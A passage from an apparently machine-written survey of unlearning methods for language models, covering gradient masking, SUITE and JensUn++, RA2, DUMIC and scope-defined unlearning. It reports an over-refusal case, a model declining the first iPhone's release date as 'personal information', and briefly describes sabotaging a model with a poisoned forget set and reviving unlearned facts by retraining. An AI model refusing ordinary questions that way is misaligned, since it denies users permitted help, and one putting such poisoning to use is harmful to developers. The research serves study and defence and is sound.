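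They did this with *selective gradient masking*, a way of training a model so that one subject depends mainly on a small, reserved group of parameters. Ordinary training has a forward pass, in which the model predicts text, and a backward pass, which computes a gradient for each parameter, meaning how to change it to reduce the error. In each of the model's 16 layers, Wybitul and colleagues reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. They then handled Wikipedia articles in three ways:

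- On biology articles, the forward pass is normal, but the procedure sets the gradients of all unreserved parameters to zero. Only the reserved parameters learn.
- On a random 10% of other articles, the procedure sets the reserved parameters to zero during the forward pass. The rest of the model learns to predict the text without them.
- On the remaining articles, training is ordinary and can change every parameter.

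Six models with 254 million parameters each trained on the same text, with masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training steps. Three measures of the models' activations confirmed that more masking left biology better separated from other subjects, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%.

Next, Wybitul and colleagues unlearned biology from every model with RMU and two other methods. Weighted gradient ascent raises the model's loss, with the most weight on the words it predicts most confidently, while also training on the retain set. Weight divergence regularization trains on the retain set while pushing the parameters away from their original values. Because the six models started with different levels of skill, they measured the rise in each model's prediction loss and compared the damage to other subjects when loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

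At that level of forgetting, weighted gradient ascent and RMU did about 4 times less damage to the most disentangled models than to the unmasked model. Under weight divergence regularization, the difference was about 1.3 times, and the error ranges overlapped. That method's objective contains no biology text, which may be why separating biology made less difference to it. RMU did little damage to any model, so its fourfold difference is small in absolute terms, and the model with 20% masking did about as well as those with much more.

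The evidence is weakest for medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the subjects closest to biology and most relevant to the question of scope. The unlearning methods did not train on these subjects, and the results were less consistent. Weighted gradient ascent again did about 4 times more damage in the unmasked model. Weight divergence regularization gave the expected order but with overlapping errors, and RMU gave no clear order.

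Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may alter properties of a model other than entanglement. For example, it also concentrates biology knowledge in a few parameters, which could make that knowledge easier to remove even if entanglement had no effect. They also trained only one model at each level of masking and repeated only the unlearning stage. Still, their experiment provides better evidence than the earlier comparisons, because neither the data nor the unlearning method can explain the difference between the models.

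Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), who invented selective gradient masking, had used it to remove knowledge directly. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, they trained a model of the same size with masking throughout, then set the reserved parameters to zero. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data, one without biology articles and the other also without articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The masked model had less knowledge of biology than either filtered model, whether the models were compared at the same level of skill in general subjects or in the neighboring subjects.

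Masking did better because labels are imperfect. Articles on medicine contain biology, so a filter must either keep that biology or discard the medicine too. With masking, the reserved parameters can absorb much of the target material that the labels miss. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target. They left 144 million tokens (word pieces) of Spanish unlabeled. Without its reserved parameters, the model was only as good at Spanish as ordinary training on 965,000 Spanish tokens would make it.

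The removed biology was also harder to restore. The masked model and the strictly filtered model each needed 350 steps of further training on biology to match an unfiltered model, while a model unlearned with RMU needed only 50. But masking slowed training on general knowledge by about 5%. Shilov and colleagues measured only prediction loss, and their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities. A follow-up called GRAM puts different kinds of dangerous knowledge into modules that developers can switch off. According to *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, it worked in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but Anthropic has not applied it to its production models. Both methods require developers to choose the target before training, so they can't help with a deletion request for an existing model.

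### Whether unlearning changes the right parameters

Nobody knows exactly which parameters store a fact in an ordinary model, so Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, chose the parameters in advance. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on the personal details of invented people. They split the people into six groups and used masking to let each group's details change only its own 5% of the eligible parameters. The unlearning methods then had to remove three groups' details and keep those of the other three.

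They scored each method by how well its changes distinguished the parameters holding the forget set from all others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods was SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, at 0.515. It suppressed the addresses well, but its changes were almost unrelated to where the model stored them. A version of GradDiff given the right parameters in advance scored 0.915, forgot slightly more, and did less harm to general ability. It also leaked the fewest addresses when an attacker trained the model further on other people's details, although SimNPO did equally well for phone and driver's license numbers.

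Boglioni and colleagues always used different kinds of personal data for the forget and retain sets, because some methods had unlearned poorly in early trials when both sets covered the same kind. Those early results fit Chang and Lee's finding that questions asking for the same kind of fact are hard to separate.

Precise targeting may help less in ordinary models, since knowledge there may not be confined to a few parameters, as Boglioni and colleagues note. But there is some evidence that it still helps. When Guo et al. (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, restricted unlearning to components involved in looking up facts, the forgetting held up better across question formats and had fewer side effects.

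### How the model first learned the target

Research on under-forgetting has focused mostly on rewording, which is easier to study than deduction. This research does not explain why methods fail at deep unlearning.

A model may learn a fact as one particular sentence or in a more flexible form. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, compared the two by training models on invented facts, with either one description of each fact or several paraphrases. They then removed some facts by gradient ascent or task vectors, using a forget set that contained the original training text, one new description, or several new ones. They tested whether forgetting had spread to wordings used in neither training nor unlearning.

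Learning from paraphrases gave an equal or better trade-off between forgetting and retention in 44 of 48 comparisons. The comparisons are not independent, because they come from 24 experiments, each scored in two ways. Many of the gains were also small. On the TOFU-based data, one of the two scores rose only from 0.50 to 0.51 in every experiment.

One possible explanation is that paraphrases teach the model to connect different wordings to the same stored fact, so weakening that fact affects all of them. Before unlearning, models trained on paraphrases were better at recalling facts from unfamiliar wordings. On the family data, Llama2-7B gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.68 after training on paraphrases and 0.47 after training on single descriptions. But the researchers did not look inside the models to test this explanation.

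The same study found that over-forgetting can result from mixing many facts about one person in each training passage. Removing some of those facts generally damaged the others at about the same rate. On a scale where 0.5 means target and retained facts fade equally fast, the results ranged from 0.45 to 0.61. They improved by 0.02 to 0.13 when the target was everything about a person, and by 0.09 to 0.14 when each fact had its own sentence within the passage. DUSK's documents, which mix facts to delete with facts to keep, are therefore hard cases for unlearning. Rewriting such documents could help, but a developer would have to do it before training. Wu and colleagues also studied only facts added to existing models by further training.

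The order of training also affects whether forgetting spreads to a reworded answer. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Llama-3.2-3B on 40 unsafe requests, each paired with a refusal and two harmful answers that meant the same thing in different words. Every copy saw the same data, but in one of six orders. The researchers then used gradient ascent to unlearn only one of the harmful wordings. In two of the orders, the other wording also became less likely than the refusal. In the remaining four, forgetting did not spread to it.

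This was a small experiment with one model and one method, and it tested rewordings of the answer, not of the question. The model had also learned both wordings directly, which may make the second one harder to remove than a paraphrase it had never seen. But the forget set, the method and the content of the training data were the same across the orders, so they can't explain the difference between them.

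In larger experiments, Yu and colleagues also found that training history affects unlearning. They trained five models, ranging from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on four data sets in different orders and then unlearned one of the sets. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the model had learned that set last.

They explain the dependence on order mathematically for a much simpler system, a linear model with more parameters than it needs to fit its data. Suppose two copies learn the same data in different orders and end up with parameters that differ by Δθ₀. After *t* steps of gradient ascent on the same forget set, the difference is

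$$\Delta\theta_t=(I+M)^t\,\Delta\theta_0,\qquad M=\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^{\top}X_U$$

Here η is the step size, X_U contains the *k* inputs in the forget set, and *I* is the identity matrix. Each step multiplies the part of the difference that lies along the forget set's inputs by a factor greater than one. The copies' predictions therefore move apart exponentially, and after enough steps at least one copy must be far from the model that retraining would produce.

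A method that uses only the forget set, as gradient ascent and NPO do in their basic forms, therefore cannot match the retrained model for every possible training history, as the retraining standard requires. The proof covers only linear models and methods that don't use a retain set, though in the experiments, language models diverged similarly within a few steps. Developers who download a model rarely know the order of its training, so they can't assume that a method whose forgetting extended to paraphrases in one model will do the same in theirs.

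## Methods that try to control the boundary (2025 to 2026)

Developers can't reliably predict how far forgetting will spread from a forget set, so several teams have tried to control the spread. Some add information about the boundary to the training data. Others change where unlearning moves a model's activations, or which facts it removes.

### SUITE and the Challenger disaster

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, by a team in Tübingen, starts from the observation that the facts to forget are few but people can ask about each in countless ways, while the knowledge to keep is too large to list. The team's data set, SUITE, provides examples of what to forget and what to keep for four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness, and Britney Spears's conservatorship.

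For the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the researchers chose 25 facts to forget. They ask about each one in three ways:

- A direct question names the shuttle: "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?"
- A reverse question gives the fact and asks what it refers to: "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?"
- An indirect question identifies the event by a clue: "After how many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur?"

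The forget set has direct and reverse questions, while indirect ones appear only in the test. Each question comes in 15 variants, some reworded and some with a blank to fill in. One language model wrote the training variants and another wrote the test variants, so that a method couldn't succeed by adapting to one style. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of its questions gets the unlearned model to reveal it.

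SUITE's retain questions fall into 16 tiers at increasing distance from the target. The closest tier covers facts about the shuttle other than the accident, such as the year of its first flight. Later tiers cover the shuttle Columbia and its disaster, then other accidents and space missions. The five most distant tiers appear only in the test.

Three further groups of retain questions have little or no connection to the topic. Questions in the first group, such as "How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?", copy the form of a forget question. They address the problem of sentence form that Chang and Lee had identified. Questions in the second group share a word with the target, such as one about the depth of the ocean at Challenger Deep. The third group tests general knowledge.

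To find out what this detail adds, the researchers also built a simpler version modeled on an earlier benchmark of lesser-known historical facts. Its forget set had only direct questions, its retain set covered five of the tiers, and it tested retention with reworded training questions. They used it to unlearn the disaster from Llama-3.2-3B, then tested the results with both versions.

RMU looked successful on the simpler test, where the model revealed 4% of the facts. That figure rose to 80% when the researchers added indirect questions, and reverse questions brought out 100%. RMU's effect also appeared whenever a question contained the capitalized "Challenger", but not when it contained "challenger". The model may have learned to react to the name, which the reverse and indirect examples above don't contain.

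The simpler test also failed to detect over-forgetting. NPO scored 76.5% on that test's retain questions, far above the original model's 27.7%, presumably because it had memorized the answers during training. On new questions from the same five tiers, it scored 20.8%, against 36.0% for the original model. RMU, GradDiff and two other methods scored 0% in the closest tier, where the original model had scored 44%. The simpler retain set had no questions about the shuttle, so it could not test whether a model had forgotten the shuttle along with the disaster.

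The researchers then trained the same methods on SUITE. The table shows five of the six methods, all scored on the full SUITE test. "Facts revealed" counts any fact that at least one question brought out. JensUn++ is the successor to JensUn, an earlier method from the same group.

| Method | Facts revealed: simpler data → SUITE | Retain accuracy: simpler data → SUITE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 51.1% |
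| GradDiff | 16% → 4% | 23.8% → 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% → 12% | 40.8% → 39.8% |
| RMU | 100% → 100% | 46.9% → 49.8% |
| JensUn | 12% → 0% | 45.7% → 49.1% |
| JensUn++ | 4% → 0% | 47.1% → 50.5% |

Better data improved both forgetting and retention for GradDiff, while for NPO it greatly improved forgetting but not retention. Much of NPO's improvement came from reverse questions, which its training now included. The share of facts revealed by these questions fell from 92% to 0%, compared with a drop from 28% to 12% on direct and indirect questions together. The comparison also favors SUITE somewhat, because the team tuned the methods trained on it with the full set of question types and the others with the simpler test.

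RMU's failure is harder to explain. Even after training on reverse questions, the RMU model revealed 96% of the facts when asked such questions. At the strongest setting tried, it still revealed 76%, and its accuracy on MMLU fell to 23.5%, about what guessing would give.

### JensUn++ and learned refusal

Methods that only suppress an answer don't specify what the model should write in its place, so it may produce gibberish or invent something damaging about a real person, as some unlearned models did when asked about Britney Spears. JensUn++ instead trains the model to refuse. For Llama, the refusal is "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." The researchers took most of this wording from the model's own replies to unanswerable questions, such as one about the currency of an invented country.

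On retain questions, JensUn++ trains the model to match the original model's behavior. At each word, it penalizes differences between the probabilities that the current and original models give to every possible next word. On forget questions, it penalizes the model's distance from the refusal.

A model could learn to refuse at the start of a reply but still state the fact if the reply already began with part of it. To prevent this, JensUn++ begins half of its forget examples with part of the original answer and trains the model to switch to the refusal from there. Without this step, the model revealed 48% of the Challenger facts instead of none, even though its error on the training examples was almost zero.

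The two goals also compete during training. At first the model still matches its original self on retain questions, so the push to forget dominates. Later the model has learned to refuse, and the push to retain dominates. JensUn++ corrects for this by rescaling the forget loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_f\,\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_f+\lambda_r\,\mathcal{L}_r,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_f\rVert+\epsilon}$$

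Here $\mathcal{L}_f$ and $\mathcal{L}_r$ are the forget and retain losses, and $g_f$ and $g_r$ are their gradients with respect to the model's output scores. The constants $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_r$ set the overall balance, and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. When the forget gradient is much larger than the retain gradient, α is small, which reduces the forget gradient's influence.

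JensUn++ pairs each retain question with a forget question in the same format, so the model has to tell them apart by content. Without pairing, retain accuracy on the Challenger test fell from 50.5% to 48.0%. Leaving the look-alike questions out of the training data lowered accuracy to 48.5%, more than leaving out the shared-word or general-knowledge questions did. These differences are small but fit the earlier evidence that sentence form matters.

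The hardest test was to unlearn all four topics one after another, because later training can revive facts a model seemed to have forgotten. Llama-3.2-3B originally revealed 95% of the 100 facts. After JensUn++, it revealed 3%, all from the last topic, and questions in French or Spanish or framed as role-play did not elicit any more. After JensUn, the next-best method, it revealed 14% and answered 77% of forget questions with gibberish.

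Retain accuracy fell only from 53.2% to 51.6% overall, but accuracy on the closest tier fell from 44.0% to 38.7%. That is a drop from 33 to 29 correct answers out of 75, so the loss is small and the estimate is rough. On a second model, Ministral-3-3B, accuracy on the closest tier fell from 38.7% to 29.3%. The original models answered fewer than half of the closest-tier questions correctly, so there was little knowledge whose loss could be measured.

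A model that has learned to refuse may still store the fact. After Llama unlearned only the Challenger disaster with JensUn++, its answers revealed none of the facts, but further training brought back 16% of them, or 48% when the refusal didn't begin with "Unfortunately". If unlearning had erased the facts, one word in the refusal should hardly matter. JensUn++ controls the model's answers more convincingly than it removes the stored facts. That may be enough for a company that runs the model itself, but it is weaker protection once others can retrain the model.

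### Moving activations toward nearby text

RMU pushes the activations on forget-set text in a random direction, which may leave them where the model's later layers can't use them. This could explain why an RMU model also fails at a harmless question when hazardous text comes before it. *RA2* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving the activations to where the model can still use them.

RA2 first collects 5,000 reference points, called anchors, from the model's activations on ordinary Wikipedia text. For each word-piece of forget-set text, it finds the three nearest anchors and pulls the activation toward them by reducing

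$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}=\sum_{j}\alpha_j\,\big(1-\cos(u,r_j)\big)$$

where *u* is the activation, $r_j$ is an anchor, and the weight $\alpha_j$ is larger for closer anchors. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction, so the loss shrinks as *u* turns toward its neighbors. A second term keeps the next layer's activations on retain-set text close to their original values.

The main test placed a WMDP question about hazardous knowledge before an unrelated MMLU question and scored only the second. The original Zephyr-7B answered 55.9% correctly, compared with 29.5% after RMU and 42.2% after RA2. The two methods had removed similar amounts of hazardous knowledge, and the resulting models did equally well on MMLU questions asked alone.

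Ling and colleagues also tried pushing activations away from the anchors instead of toward them. The model forgot roughly as much, but accuracy on the MMLU questions fell from 43.0% to 24.0%. Since little else changed, this is good evidence that the direction matters. On Qwen3-8B, RA2's lead over RMU was smaller, at 50.6% to 44.5%. The original model had scored 73.0%.

Like BLUR's joined questions, this test keeps the two topics separate, so it can't show whether RA2 would preserve the knowledge of ordinary virology that RMU damages.

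### Cutting the paths to a target

SUITE's indirect questions still ask for the target fact itself, so they don't test whether someone could deduce it from other facts. Deep unlearning aims to prevent such deductions. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* presents DUMIC, a method that searches a model for the facts that make the deduction possible and removes as few of them as it can.

Suppose the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the Harry Potter novels, are siblings. DUMIC prompts the model for people and things related to Ron, checks how each is related to him, and repeats the search from there until it reaches Ginny. It also searches the model's activations for names missing from the answers. It might find a path through Arthur, who is the father of both Ron and Ginny. A language model then checks whether the facts on each path imply the target, and DUMIC keeps the paths whose facts the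 original model has learned.

To break a path, it is enough to remove one fact from it. DUMIC chooses the set of facts C that breaks every path at the lowest total cost:

$$C^{*}=\arg\min_{C}\sum_{t\in C}c(t)$$

The penalty c(t) for removing fact *t* is the model's confidence in that fact, so the method prefers to remove facts with lower confidence. It adds the selected facts to the forget set, then unlearns the set with an ordinary method such as NPO.

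The researchers tested DUMIC on 100 Harry Potter facts. The table gives results for NPO with retain-set training. The "paths" score measures how much the model has forgotten of the facts someone could use to deduce the targets, and a higher score is better. "Nearby" is the share of answers about other closely connected facts that stayed the same.

| Facts in the forget set | Qwen3.5-27B: paths | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby | Gemma4-31B: paths | Gemma4-31B: nearby |
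|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Targets and DUMIC's selection | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

On Qwen, removing only the supporting facts DUMIC selected gave most of the benefit of removing all of them, with much less damage to nearby knowledge. On Gemma, it also prevented most of the damage but left many paths usable. The "nearby" score excludes all supporting facts, so it doesn't count the loss of those DUMIC removed on purpose, even though a user might miss them.

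The method can cut only the paths it finds. It found at least one for 96% of the targets on Qwen and 93% on Gemma, but on Gemma it found about half as many valid paths as a search of a reference graph built from the novels. Forgetting also weakened as the list of targets grew. On Qwen, the average "paths" score over five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. The researchers suggest that the search may have missed more paths for the added targets.

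DUMIC also uses the model's confidence to choose which of several supporting facts to delete. When one fact is about a famous person and another is about an obscure one, the model will often be less confident in the second, so DUMIC would tend to delete that one, regardless of who requested the deletion.

### Mixed prompts, stated scopes and close neighbors

Three other methods change the training examples or how often the model sees them. Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, showed that someone could sabotage a model by submitting a forget set full of a common word such as "please", which then triggers forgetting in ordinary questions. Their remedy, scope-aware unlearning, also trains the model on prompts that join a forget question to a retain question, with the retain answer as the correct response. With GradDiff on a Llama model under this attack, the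 remedy raised scores on ordinary questions containing "please" from 0.160 to 0.684. It also raised the score on the forget set from 0.008 to 0.199, so the model forgot less.

*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the scope of unlearning in words. A separate reasoning model receives a phrase naming the knowledge to remove and writes an explanation and a refusal for each example in the forget set. The model being unlearned then learns to imitate these responses. When Liao and colleagues widened the phrase from "author profile" to "personal information", the model refused to give the release date of the first iPhone, on the grounds that it was personal information.

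*What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the replies it generates. The damage was again worst close to the forget set, so the method samples the retain examples closest to that set more often. On Llama-3-8B, this raised the score on neighboring knowledge from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, still below the original model's 87.6.

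### Who decides what is in scope

All six methods work on a finished model, unlike selective gradient masking. They build the boundary into the model's weights, whereas SERAC uses a separate scope classifier. The six methods differ in what determines the boundary.

| Method | What sets the boundary | Model sizes, in billions of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| JensUn++ with SUITE | Questions that a language model wrote and people checked | 3 and 9 |
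| RA2 | The forget texts and the Wikipedia text with the most similar activations | 7 and 8 |
| DUMIC | A language model's judgment of what implies the target, and the original model's confidence in each fact | 27 and 31 |
| Scope-aware unlearning | The forget and retain sets as supplied | 7 and 8 |
| Unlearning through reasoning | A short phrase, as a reasoning model interprets it | 7 and 8 |
| Reinforcement unlearning | The forget and retain sets, with extra weight on close neighbors | 3 to 8 |

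SUITE makes the boundary easiest to inspect, because anyone can read the questions and object to one. But it is laborious, with hundreds of retain questions for each topic. Describing the boundary in a phrase is much quicker, though the iPhone example shows that two words can greatly change the scope. RA2 and the reinforcement method measure closeness automatically, but closeness doesn't determine whether a neighboring fact is in scope. The year of Challenger's first flight is closely related to the disaster, and SUITE keeps it only because the researchers chose to.
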